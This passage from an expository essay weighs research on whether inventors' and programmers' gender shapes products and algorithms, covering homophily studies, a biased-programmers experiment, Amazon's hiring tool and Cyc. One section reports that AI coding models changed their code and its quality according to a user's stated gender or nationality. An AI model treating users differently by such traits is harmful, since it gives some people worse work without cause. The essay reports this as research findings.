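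These inventors chose their own subjects, so the patents can't show that being a woman caused the choice. A woman may become a biomedical inventor because she cares about ovarian cancer, while a woman who cares about bridges would work in another field and be missing from the biomedical data.

### Founders and their customers

Many patents never become products. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2023), in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, studied products that people used or bought. They found that products tend to be used by people who resemble their creators, a pattern they call innovator-consumer homophily.

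Their clearest example is phone apps. A market-research panel recorded the app use of about 10,000 Americans a month from April 2017 to June 2019. The researchers matched the apps to a database of startups funded by venture capital (money from investors who buy a stake in young companies), which gave them 3,380 apps from 1,679 startups. Only 14% of the startups had a female founder, and 6% were backed by a female venture capital partner.

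They then fitted a regression, which finds the straight line that best relates two quantities, in this case the fraction of an app's founders who were women and the fraction of time on the app that women accounted for. The slope of the line, or coefficient, was 0.092, which means that women's share of use time was 9.2 percentage points higher for apps with all-female founders than for apps with all-male founders. Since the average share was 54.2%, the predicted share is about 53% or 54% for an app with only male founders and about 62% or 63% for one with only female founders. The prediction for an app with one founder of each sex is halfway between, but only because the method assumes a straight line.

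The estimate's margin of error runs from about 2.5 to 16 points, so the difference is probably real but could be quite small.

The difference fell only slightly, to 8.2 points, when Einiö and his co-authors compared apps within the same category, such as photography or social networking, so the kinds of apps women and men found seem to explain little of it. Most of the difference came from apps with more than 90% or less than 10% female use. Some of those extremes may be due to chance, because an app used by only three panel members can easily have no men among them. Giving more weight to heavily used apps left the result much the same, which is some reassurance.

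The researchers repeated the comparison for groceries and other packaged goods, using barcodes to trace each product to its manufacturer, and then for whole industries in the United States and Finland. All the figures in the table come from the 2023 version of the paper.

| Products and makers | Average share of women among customers | Difference if the makers are all women, in percentage points |
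|---|---|---|
| Phone apps, founders | 54.2% | +9.2 |
| Phone apps, investors | 54.2% | +16.0 |
| Packaged goods, founders | 25.6% | +4.7 |
| Packaged goods, patent inventors | 26.5% | +2.7 |
| US industries, patent inventors | 57.3% | +2.2 |
| Finnish industries, patent inventors | 56.9% | +4.8 |
| Finnish industries, entrepreneurs | 63.7% | +3.0 |

The average is much lower for packaged goods because it counts only sales to households with a female head, which seems to leave out most married couples. A measure based on the proportion of women in each household gave similar results. The difference also remained when the researchers allowed for prices.

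For packaged goods, the difference is larger for founders than for inventors. Einiö and colleagues suggest that a founder can set a company's aim, while inventors carry out aims that somebody else has chosen. This fits the evidence from code review, where the people who can approve changes have more influence than those who propose them. However, the sample is small, with 158 packaged-goods startups, of which about 38 had a female founder.

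The largest figure in the table is for investors, and it has two very different explanations. Women investors may push startups towards products for women, or startups that already have such products may end up with women investors because men turned them down. The regression can't separate the two. The estimate also depends on roughly 100 startups with at least one woman investor, and its margin of error puts it anywhere from about 4 to 28 points.

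Einiö and his co-authors also combine their American results into one figure, in which the share of women among the customers of female innovators is 21.8% above the baseline. They averaged the results for founders of app and packaged goods startups, then added the result for patent inventors across industries, so the sum mixes founders with inventors. If they had used the packaged-goods figure for inventors throughout, the total would have been nearer 15%. They also assume that the rest of the economy, from cars to insurance, resembles apps and packaged goods.

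### Mostly the same customers

These are differences between averages, and women's and men's products overlap a great deal. Women's share of use time has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 38 points across apps, about four times the 9.2-point difference. On the published figures, founders' sex accounts for only about 1% of the variation in who uses an app, so knowing it hardly helps predict an app's users.

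Creators resemble their customers in family income and age as well as sex. American entrepreneurs from the richest fifth of families work in industries where the share of sales to high-income households is 4.15% higher than in the industries of those from the poorest fifth. The difference between industries by inventors' sex is about the same size, at 3.9%. Founders who are ten years older sell packaged goods to customers who are, on average, about 16 months older.

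An app's share of use time was 8.6 points higher in the founder's own state than in other states, so living in the same state as the founder mattered about as much as being of the same sex. Founders know people in their own state, recruit their first users nearby and may sell a service that exists only there. Nearness can therefore produce a difference this large without inborn traits, and a similar difference between women and men doesn't require the fixed traits that essentialism assumes.

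The same is true of the paper's own historical example. Josephine Cochrane, who patented a dishwashing machine in 1886, wanted to protect her fine china and avoid washing it by hand. Being a woman in the nineteenth century gave her a reason to think about washing up, but so did owning fine china, which most women of the period did not have.

### Is the pattern fading?

If women and men invent differently because they have led different lives, the difference should shrink as their lives become more alike. The evidence on this conflicts.

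In the patents Koning and colleagues studied, the link between women inventors and a focus on women's health lasted for decades but weakened over time. The researchers suggest this may be because public funders increasingly promoted research on women's health, so male scientists who would not have thought of the subject could get grants for it.

Einiö and his co-authors found no such decline. Each year from 1984 to 2014, women's share of sales was about two percentage points higher in female inventors' industries than in male inventors', while the proportion of inventors who were women rose from 5% to 13%. In *Social push and the direction of innovation*, the version that the *American Economic Review* accepted in October 2025, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025) again describe the pattern as stable in recent decades. They conclude from the 1984–2014 figures that it would probably persist if many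 more women became inventors.

The two findings may be compatible, because the sorting of women and men into industries could stay steady while the difference between their inventions shrinks within some industries. The stable figure covers only which industry an inventor works in, so it would not change if men in the medical industry started to work on endometriosis. Koning and his co-authors looked at the subject of each patent, so they could see a shift of that kind.

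The forecast is less certain than the trend, because the rise from 5% to 13% took place while women were a small minority in most companies and trades. It's hard to know what would happen at 40%, when many of the women joining would be less unusual than the early ones and the men would have spent their careers working with women.

### The company men keep

Two studies suggest that such company matters. Both examine men whose surroundings became less male.

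Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied 76 American universities, including Yale and Princeton, that admitted only men until some point between 1960 and 1990. Because the universities switched in different years, the researchers could compare the change in publications after one university admitted women with the change over the same period at universities that switched at other times. The database they used includes about a million papers by researchers at these universities, and they counted a paper as gender-related if its title or abstract contained certain keywords.

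Three to six years after a university made the change, women were on average 28% of its graduating class, and its researchers were publishing 44% more gender-related papers. Most of the increase was in work on female subjects or on differences between the sexes. The universities also hired more women, but the changing proportion of women among researchers explains only 6% of the rise. Researchers who were there before the change, most of them men, published 57% more gender-related papers a year than they would otherwise have done.

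Truffa and Wong found evidence of three ways students could affect their teachers' research. Course catalogues listed more classes on gender, so teachers may have come across new questions while preparing them. More of the papers had female co-authors. And in psychology, where researchers have traditionally used undergraduates as their subjects, the increase was concentrated in experiments. Psychologists who had studied only men, because only men were on campus, now had women to study as well, even if their own attitudes hadn't changed.

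The results would be misleading if the universities that switched earliest were also the ones whose professors were already becoming interested in gender. The women's movement was growing in the 1960s and 1970s, and students were demanding mixed education. Truffa and Wong argue that administrators switched mainly for financial reasons, because all-male universities were losing good applicants. They also found that the increase was concentrated in the universities where the number of women students rose most. That makes the general mood of the period a less likely explanation, though universities that recruited women enthusiastically may also have had more sympathetic faculty.

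Every 79 additional women students led to about one extra gender-related paper a year, a modest effect in absolute terms. Truffa and Wong calculate that growing numbers of women undergraduates could account for 19% of the overall increase in such research between 1960 and 2015.

Scholars can easily follow their curiosity, but business founders may not be able to. Einiö and his co-authors therefore tested whether the people founders studied with also affect what they sell. They used Finnish records of 51,186 people who studied between 1999 and 2013 and went on to run a business. Students choose their own courses, so comparing mostly female courses with mostly male ones would not isolate the effect of classmates. But the mix of women and men on a given course at a given school varies from year to year largely by chance, so the researchers compared neighbouring year groups. They also checked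 that the proportion of women in a student's year did not predict anything in the student's earlier life that was relevant to the outcome.

Men who had studied with more women later ran businesses in industries with more women customers. For each 34-percentage-point increase in the share of women among a man's classmates (one standard deviation across the whole sample), women's share of sales in his industry was 0.64 points higher. For women entrepreneurs, the gender mix of classmates made no significant difference.

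The effect is small, about a fifth of the three-point gap between female and male entrepreneurs in Finland. It is also an extrapolation, because the chance variation between neighbouring year groups was only about 7 points, equivalent to swapping one man for one woman in a class of 15. The result appears only among men, not in the sample as a whole, and a rough calculation from the published errors puts the difference between the men's and women's results only on the edge of significance. The paper suggests that women already know plenty about men's tastes, because most of the investors and colleagues they deal with are men. This is plausible, but it was offered to explain a result that looked surprising, and it needs testing on other data.

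Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025) now present the peer study in a separate paper, *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality*. They report the same pattern and use an economic model to estimate that differences in college classmates explain about a quarter of homophily by gender. They found a similar effect for social class. Contact with students from poorer families made people more likely to found a business in a "necessities" industry such as food, and the effect was largest among those from rich families.

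Findings like these are hard for an essentialist to explain, since the men at Yale were still men after the student body came to include women. They fit much better with mutual shaping. But the evidence doesn't make identity irrelevant. Even if the estimate of a quarter is right, three-quarters of the gender gap in Finland has other sources, which might include childhood, family duties, friends outside college or what investors expect women to sell.

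### Do inventors just follow the money?

Many economists would start with the simpler explanation that invention follows market size, because a product that many people will pay for is worth more effort to develop. On this view, the sex of the inventor hardly matters, since anybody who wants to make money will look for the largest group of unsatisfied customers.

Market size can explain much about which products exist, but not homophily. Women account for slightly more than half of the time people spend on apps, so male founders have little commercial reason to ignore them. Male and female founders of photography apps face the same market, so if market size were the only influence, their apps should have the same mix of users on average.

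A better version of the argument is that people make more money from customers they understand. A woman may see a gap in the market for women that a man would have to pay researchers to find. Homophily, here the tendency to build for people like oneself, would then be profitable, and market forces would produce it.

The Finnish data give some reason to doubt this. If studying with women had taught men about a profitable opportunity, those men should have earned more. Their estimated income was instead slightly lower, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Contact with poorer students likewise changed which industry people entered without affecting their income. Einiö and colleagues conclude that social experience changes the direction of innovation independently of financial incentives, an effect they call "social push".

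That conclusion is reasonable, but one would expect the same finding if several industries offered about the same income and people chose the one they knew best. Money could still rule out most of the options. A study of people who became entrepreneurs can't show how many Finns thought of a product for women and dropped it because it would not be profitable.

The 2023 paper also estimates the economic cost of social push. In its model, barriers that keep women out of innovation leave fewer products that suit women, so women get less satisfaction from the same money. The paper puts the resulting difference in the cost of living between women and men at 18.2%, almost as large as the gender pay gap, and estimates that removing the barriers would raise long-run growth from 2% to 3.4% a year. These estimates are much less certain than the measurements behind them, because they assume that homophily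 would stay the same as the number of women inventors grew several times over, and they rely on a standard formula for how much people value variety. Growth of 3.4% would also be extraordinary for a rich country, which is a reason to doubt the model.

### Who tries it first

Founders usually find out whether a product could make money by showing an early version to some users. If those users are mostly men, a product for women can look like a failure. Cao, Koning and Nanda (2024), in *Sampling bias in entrepreneurial experiments*, studied this on Product Hunt, a website where about 20 new technology products appear on the front page each day and users vote for the ones they like. Most users work in startups or invest in them, and nine in ten are men. Startups launch there to attract customers, get reactions and impress investors.

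The researchers used a machine-learning program to score the product descriptions of 5,742 young startups, launched between October 2016 and October 2018, by their likely appeal to women or men. Thinx, which makes period underwear, scored in the top 5% for appeal to women, and Hims, which then sold treatments for hair loss and erectile dysfunction, in the bottom 5%. Votes matched the scores fairly well, since men were 25% less likely to vote for products in the quarter with the most appeal to women.

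Cao and colleagues compared that quarter with the quarter that appealed least to women, measuring growth by visits to each startup's own website. In the six months before launch, the two groups grew at similar rates. In the year after launch, the products for women grew 45% less and were five percentage points more likely to become inactive. This was true whether women or men had founded the startup.

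Products for women might have done worse for some other reason, such as weaker ideas or a smaller market among people who read technology websites. To test this, the researchers used changes in the number of women on the site that were unrelated to the products being launched. These changes came from the site's daily newsletter, which often features a product launched some time earlier. When that product appealed strongly to women, more women visited the site that day and also saw the new launches. On those days, the gap between products for women and products for men shrank towards zero.

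This is the strongest evidence of cause in these studies, because the founders could not control how many women visited the website on launch day. If products for women were simply worse, or the market for them too small, a few more women that day should not have mattered a year later. The result also weakens the market-size explanation because founders and investors were reacting to a distorted picture of the market.

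For up to four years after a launch, founders invested less in the technology of products for women, and venture capitalists were less likely to fund them. Both effects depended on who had been on the website on launch day. Fewer women saw these products and recommended them to friends, which may be the whole explanation. Founders may also have drawn the wrong lesson from the votes. Even a founder who knew that most voters were men would have had too few women's votes to learn much from.

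The startups on Product Hunt tested their products early, which the makers of the Digital City and New Topia largely failed to do. But the testing hurt products aimed at women, because it replaced one narrow picture of the user with another. A woman who designs something she knows other women need can lose her confidence or her funding when the people judging it are mostly men who don't need it.

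Website visits are an imperfect measure of sales, and a score based on a product's description is a rough guide to its customers. Cao and colleagues also can't explain why the startups didn't make up the loss elsewhere in the following months. One reason may be that the startups had few better alternatives. In late 2019, men made up an estimated 75% of visitors to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and 79% of visitors to Hacker News, a popular forum for technology news.

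## Do biased algorithms come from biased programmers?

Women and men who choose their own projects build somewhat different products, but that doesn't show whether they would do the same job differently. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave the same job to about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women. A machine-learning engineer supplies training data, in this case records of people with known maths scores, and chooses a method for deriving a program's rules from the data instead of writing them out.

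The researchers wanted to compare two common explanations of why algorithms are biased, meaning that their predictions are systematically wrong for some group. The first is that the training data may leave people out or carry over past unfairness, so any competent engineer would get a biased program from it. The second is that programmers, who are mostly men, may pass on their prejudices or blind spots. The popular claim that a product mirrors the people who built it depends heavily on the second explanation.

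### Four hundred programs for one task

Each engineer had to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of facts that appear on a job application. The data came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. The engineers then ran their programs on 20,000 people who were not in the training data. Those people had taken the test, so the researchers could check 8.2 million predictions against real scores.

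They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- **Biased data:** the engineers got a sample that was skewed against women, as samples often are in practice.
- **Representative data:** the sample had no such skew.
- **Reminder:** the engineers got the biased data and a non-technical note saying that algorithms can be biased.
- **Reminder and guidance:** they also got a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

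In *Biased Programmers?*, the registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience" whose members fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. To take an invented example, suppose women and men with the same education and job both average 270 points, but the women in the sample happen to average 260. A program that fits this sample well will predict 10 points less for a woman than for a comparable man. A careful engineer who trusts the sample will get this result whether or not they believe that women are bad at maths.

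To detect such deductions, the researchers had the programs score pairs of people who were identical except for their recorded gender, so any difference between the two predictions had to come from that entry. This isolates the effect of gender better than the usual method of changing the name on a CV, because a name can also suggest age or class.

The gender swap misses indirect bias, though. A program that ignores gender will always pass, even if it marks down people in jobs that mostly women do. Some engineers leave gender out to make a program fairer. One practitioner interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) removed city and gender from a model and found it "more fair without them". The real test scores are a useful second check because they show whether a program underestimates women on average, whatever information it uses.

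### The data mattered most

Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Women and minority engineers did not write measurably less biased code than others, and neither did engineers who scored low on an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked gender with careers.

The study could have missed a modest gender difference, because only about 116 of the 400 engineers were women, or roughly 29 in each group. But the data was skewed against women, so if women are generally better at noticing bias against women, the difference had a good chance of showing up here. The researchers had also registered the comparison by gender in advance, so they did not pick it after seeing the results.

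The finding that the bias came mostly from the data depends on how skewed the data were, which the researchers chose. With a milder skew, the data would have explained less of the bias and differences between programmers would have explained more. The experiment shows that a realistic skew can outweigh those differences, but it can't establish a general ratio between the two causes.

The researchers also varied the rewards at random. Engineers with representative data responded more strongly to them and spent more hours on the task, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. This extra effort accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data.

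The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the guidance were probably more skilled to begin with, so it may not fully explain their success.

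### Why two men make the same mistakes

The engineers' backgrounds did make a difference in one respect. Engineers from the same demographic group, particularly the same gender, made correlated prediction errors, so two men's programs tended to be wrong about the same people in the same direction. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's was therefore more accurate than averaging two men's.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose two programs have errors with the same variance *v*, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. If *r* is 1, the errors rise and fall together, and if *r* is 0, they are unrelated. The variance of the averaged prediction's error is:

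(*v* + *v* + 2*rv*) / 4 = *v*(1 + *r*) / 2

Averaging the two programs' ratings doesn't reduce a bias they share. If each program rates women *b* points too low, the average is also *b* points too low.

Suppose two programs each rate women 10 points too low on average, and each also makes random errors with a variance of 100, so a typical error is 10 points. If the two programs' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their ratings reduces the variance only to 95. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance falls to 75 and the typical error to about 8.7 points. In both cases, the averaged ratings are still 10 points too low for women.

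These correlations are invented, and in practice the gap between a pair of men and a mixed pair is probably smaller. All the programmers worked from the same kind of application, which can't show that an applicant had an excellent maths teacher or slept badly before the test. Their programs will all make the same errors on these applicants, which raises the correlation for every pair of programmers.

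It's not clear why men's errors were more alike. They may have taken similar courses and chosen similar methods. Most subjects did the task as homework, so some may also have discussed it with friends of the same sex, although the researchers adapted the experiment to deal with cheating. The registered plan doesn't mention correlated errors, which is another reason to replicate the study.

The result is also of limited use to a company deciding whom to hire. Once the programs exist, the company can measure how closely their errors match and combine the two that differ most, whoever wrote them. Teams often write one program together rather than averaging several, and a mixed team that agrees on a single method would lose the benefit of averaging. Many design decisions, such as whether a smart house should do the laundry, cannot be averaged.

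### How the press told it

In December 2020, VentureBeat reported on a study by Cowgill and colleagues at a web address containing the words "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias". The study did not find this, and VentureBeat later changed the headline and text and said that it had misinterpreted the findings. We Count's *Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key*, an entry on a Canadian inclusive-design site, lists the same article under a title that credits diverse teams with "reducing algorithmic bias".

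The corrected article is more accurate, since it reports that individuals in every group were about equally biased. But it concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", which still confuses bias with error. The paper claims that averaging improves predictions, but averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. A mixed pair would have been less biased than two men only if women's programs had been less biased than men's, or biased in the opposite direction, and the researchers found no evidence of either.

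VentureBeat also suggests that confidence might help explain the gender result, citing surveys in which women and girls were less confident than men and boys about computing. Low confidence might affect how a woman works, but it doesn't explain why two men would misjudge the same person.

### Choices the engineers did not have

The researchers had made the most important decisions before any engineer started work: what to predict, which facts about people the engineers could use, who was in the data and how to measure success. The engineers could not collect more records of women, ask an employer whether a maths test was the right measure, or refuse the job.

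Technofeminists care most about decisions like these. An unbiased algorithm that perfectly predicted scores on the maths-heavy aptitude tests of the 1960s would still have selected programmers for the wrong skill. Fixing that would have required someone with the authority to say that employers were measuring the wrong thing, and Cowgill's engineers had no way to say so.

The experiment is strong evidence that programmers' gender makes little visible difference to how biased their code is when the task and the data are fixed. It didn't test whether women would have chosen a different task or different data, and evidence about what people invent when they are free to choose suggests that they sometimes would. Wajcman can also accept that biased data matter more than biased programmers, because people decide whom to record and for what purpose. The finding is much harder to reconcile with the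 expectation that a few women on the programming team will correct the results.

The subjects were not typical professionals either. About 80% were students in a university machine-learning course, with an average of 1.2 years of work experience, though 31% of these students had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers added 60 freelancers, who averaged nearly four years of experience. Only about 5% of all the subjects, around 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to draw conclusions about those groups.

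The women in the study had also chosen machine learning and learned it in much the same way as the men. Like some of the women who ran Amsterdam's Digital City, they may have had more in common with their male peers than with women outside computing.

The rewards favoured fairness more than those at a company might. Engineers earned higher rewards for predictions that were accurate for a representative population, so correcting the skew was in their interest. A company that tests a program on records with the same skew as its training data could reward the biased version.

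### Would programmers correct bias if they felt responsible for it?

The implicit association test picks up associations that people may not endorse. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, instead asked about attitudes that people state openly. They recruited 263 programmers in the United States, about three-quarters of them men, for a five-minute online experiment.

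Half the programmers read that leading experts think programmers share responsibility for fairness in AI. The other half read that experts see programming as a technical job and leave fairness to governments, companies and other specialists. The second text also said that fully autonomous systems would eventually be responsible for their own decisions. The researchers associate this text with technological determinism because it makes the outcome seem beyond a programmer's control.

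Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." The average was 5.36 for those who had read that they were responsible and 4.72 for the others. Almost all of the difference came from programmers who scored higher on a standard scale of opposition to equality between social groups. They averaged 5.02 if they had read that they were responsible and 3.71 if they had read the other text. Programmers who favoured equality averaged about 5.6 or 5.7 whichever text they read.

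Women were much less opposed to equality than men, averaging 2.00 against 3.19 on that seven-point scale, so it is plausible that women on a team would care more about bias. But the two groups overlap, so an employer could not use sex to identify people with this attitude. The text also had about the same effect on women and men.

There was no neutral text, so the results can't show whether one text made programmers more willing to act or the other made them less willing. Being told what leading experts think also makes one answer look more respectable. And nobody had to correct a biased program, which takes more time and skill than agreeing with a statement.

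Together with the Columbia experiment, these results suggest that willingness to correct bias isn't enough. Cowgill's reminder also encouraged engineers to think about bias, but it hardly reduced the bias in their programs, while technical knowledge seems to have helped those who understood it. Researchers could test this by measuring programmers' attitudes and then giving them Cowgill's task, to see whether those who say they would correct bias do so.

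Warnings about bias can also lead managers to reject programs that reduce it. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, a 2020 experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Sandra Matz, exposed business decision-makers to arguments that activists use. Managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to drop AI and have people review cases by hand, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect.

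### Letting teams reject a feature

Newer experiments give developers some of the choices that Cowgill's engineers lacked. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues had 27 pairs of software students rank possible features of an AI system for approving loans. The researchers had classed eight features as good for fairness, eight as risky and eight as neutral. One risky feature would give extra scrutiny to applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. A pair could give a feature top priority or decide not to build it.

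The comparison was by sexual orientation rather than gender. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in 14 neither did. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more of the risky features, on average 5.23 out of eight against 4.29, but gave top priority to fewer of the features that were good for fairness, 1.69 against 2.21. In total, they made 6.92 good decisions out of a possible 16, against 6.50 for the other pairs. They also made slightly fewer outright mistakes, 2.15 against 2.29 per pair, a gap of about two ratings across all 13 pairs.

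Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was too small, and differences like these could easily be due to chance. They also chose to compare by sexual orientation only after the students had finished, because it happened to divide the pairs almost evenly. The paper's title is therefore much too strong. The figure for rejecting risky features is the most interesting and is worth testing in a larger study. The researchers plan to examine gender next.

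Interviews provide weaker evidence in the same direction. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals on four AI projects at one software company, who described diverse teams as better at spotting bias and more empathetic towards users. People in such teams can remember a colleague catching a problem, but they can't know whether a different team would have missed it.

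In *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability* (2024), Bimpe Ayoola and colleagues tested whether changing what developers know about users, rather than who the developers are, affects their priorities. They had aspiring developers rank features for a shopping mall's digital display and facial-recognition software, and gave some of them personas, which are short profiles of invented users. Those with personas gave antisocial features significantly lower priority than the others did, but the personas made no significant difference to features that would benefit people. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is better evidence of cause than the comparison of student pairs. It also supports the idea that developers' picture of users affects what they want to build, which is an early step in the route from designer to product.

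### When a model writes the code

Many programmers now use AI models to write code, which gives a programmer's identity another way to affect the product. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave programming tasks to two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Some requests described the user by nationality, gender or experience, using 18 profiles, and others gave no description. The models generated more than 35,000 programs.

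The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, yet traces of them appeared in up to 65% of the answers and 70% of the models' written reasoning. The quality of the code also varied measurably with the description. Some of this variation may be useful, because a beginner may need simpler code than an expert. It's much harder to justify varying the code with the user's gender.

*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with whole products. Two models built 800 websites, 40 for each of 20 invented people who differed only in name and age. The requests were otherwise the same, so any consistent difference between the websites had to come from the name or the age. Such a difference would mean that a developer's gender could affect a product even if she had the same skills, opinions and plans as her male colleagues.

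## How is the argument used to examine an algorithm's design?

The engineers in Cowgill's experiment received the task, the training data and the scoring rule ready-made. Outside an experiment somebody has to settle these things, and a maker's outlook can enter at eight points:

- Task: which problem is worth solving, and whether a computer should solve it.
- Categories: which kinds of people or things the system can tell apart.
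- Data: whose records, faces or words the system learns from.
- Labels: what counts as the right answer for each example, such as who was a good employee.
- Measure of success: which score decides that one version is better than another, and on which benchmark, meaning a standard set of test cases.
- Tolerated errors: which mistakes matter most, and how confident the system must be before it gives an answer.
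- Default presentation: what people see if they change nothing, including what comes first in a list.
- Test group: who tries the system before its release.

*From Gender Analysis to Technology Design Methodologies* (Bath, 2009) reports that early speech-recognition systems failed on women's voices because their designers had adapted them to men's. A few women in the test group would have exposed the problem. Designers can also go wrong by generalizing about women. The graphic designer Aaron Marcus drew a font-selection box with rounded shapes for white American women and a squarer one for European male intellectuals. When other researchers tested the boxes, both women and men preferred the squarer one and strongly disliked the rounded one.

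Bath also argues that the idea of a gender script is too narrow for AI, because it concerns the users designers have in mind. A job applicant doesn't use the program that scores her CV, but she is affected by the assumptions built into its categories and its definition of a good employee.

### Three sources of bias

"Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), by Batya Friedman, who studies the design of information systems, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is an early map of where such problems come from. They call a system biased only if it disadvantages some people both systematically and unfairly. A random fault is not bias, and neither is refusing a loan to somebody who never repays. They describe three sources:

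- Preexisting bias comes from society's institutions and attitudes, or from the designers' own, whether or not they are aware of them.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of computers, or from the difficulty of turning human affairs into rules and numbers.
- Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers assumed.

The American program that assigned medical graduates to hospitals served married couples badly. Couples were rare among applicants when its designers wrote the rules, but became common as more women entered medical school. The bias grew over time, and it could do so without the designers having any view about women doctors.

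Friedman and Nissenbaum also discuss the reservation systems that American Airlines and United Airlines supplied to travel agents. The ranking rules pushed some rival airlines' flights off the first screen, where agents made most of their bookings. The small screen was a technical limit, but the designers chose how to rank the flights, and the ranking benefited the airlines that owned the systems.

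Makers' attitudes are only one part of preexisting bias in this scheme. Sorting a fault by its source doesn't show who could have prevented it, though. That requires finding out who decided what, and whether the data, the market or the makers' outlook best explains the decision.

### Whose common sense?

Alison Adam used the argument to examine two large AI projects in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). Both belonged to symbolic AI, in which programs apply logical rules to stored statements instead of learning patterns from data. In *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (2022), Keyes and Creel defend the relevance of her analysis to machine learning.

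Douglas Lenat started the first project, Cyc, in 1984. Earlier programs held expert knowledge of a subject such as medicine, but they failed in odd ways near the limits of that subject because they lacked common sense. To fix this, Lenat had people enter common sense fact by fact. According to one entry, a driver in late twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the speed limit. The builders tagged it as knowledge rather than belief, meaning they thought nobody would dispute it. Adam objected that the chance of a ticket also depends on the driver's gender, age and race, and on the car.

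People wrote Cyc's entries from their own heads, so its contents can't be blamed on data. The builders acknowledged this in a label that ran together the words "the world as the builders of Cyc believe it to be". Adam describes the contents as "middle-class, male, professional knowledge". The makers' outlook explains Cyc better than it explains any other case in this section.

It is weaker evidence about gender. The speeding entry concerns race and class at least as much, and a white woman with a professional job might well have written the same entry. Adam also picked out telling entries from an enormous collection, so we can't tell how many of the rest other writers would have written differently. Researchers could find out by showing a random sample of entries to people of varied backgrounds and counting how many they dispute.

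The other project, Soar, was a general problem-solving program that Allen Newell founded. Its strategies came from careful observation of young male undergraduates solving problems at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Adam points out that the developers treated the students' identity as irrelevant to a theory of how people think. They probably chose these students for convenience, just as psychologists at all-male universities studied men because men were on campus. The narrow sample did harm only if other people solve the same puzzles differently. Adam does not show that they do, but the developers did not check either, even though they claimed their theory was general.

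Adam also proposed alternatives. One was a legal program for people deciding whether to sue over an injury. Existing programs predicted whether a case would succeed, but hers would show similar past cases and leave the decision to the user, partly because women had reason to doubt themselves when they faced the courts. Another program would model how women repair misunderstandings in conversation. She conceded that the model described white, middle-class, Anglo-American speech, so her design had a smaller version of the problem she had found in Cyc.

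### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's attempt to automate hiring shows how a judgement about what makes a good employee gets into a machine learning system even though nobody programs it in. The main source is *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on anonymous accounts from five people who knew the project.

From 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. One source said the aim was to feed in 100 CVs and get back the best five. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the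 word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges.

A majority of men among past applicants would not by itself lead a hiring program to penalise women. If 90 of every 100 applicants were men and the company hired a tenth of each sex, a program trained on who got hired would have no basis for doing so. Either Amazon's models scored people by how closely they resembled earlier applicants, or they learned from past choices that had favoured men. Reuters's reporting doesn't establish which. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumes the models scored resemblance, which makes reproducing the existing workforce "virtually guaranteed".

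Resemblance also explains why the models favored certain verbs. They learned to give little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, because those did little to distinguish candidates. That left largely differences in style, and applicants did better if they used verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon's staff edited the models to ignore the terms they had found, but they could not rule out that other words would stand in for gender. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results that were close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

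The data explain the bias well, but only together with the decision to treat past CVs as a guide to future talent. Employers in the 1960s made the same decision when they looked for applicants who resembled existing programmers. Amazon also had a strong commercial motive, since its workforce more than tripled in the three years after June 2015. The report doesn't include any information about who was on the team. A team with more women might have tested for bias sooner, but Amazon's team found the problem in only about a year.

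### Four groups instead of two

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of this kind, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, could not see the software's training data. They also found that existing benchmarks contained too few darker-skinned women to show how the software treated them.

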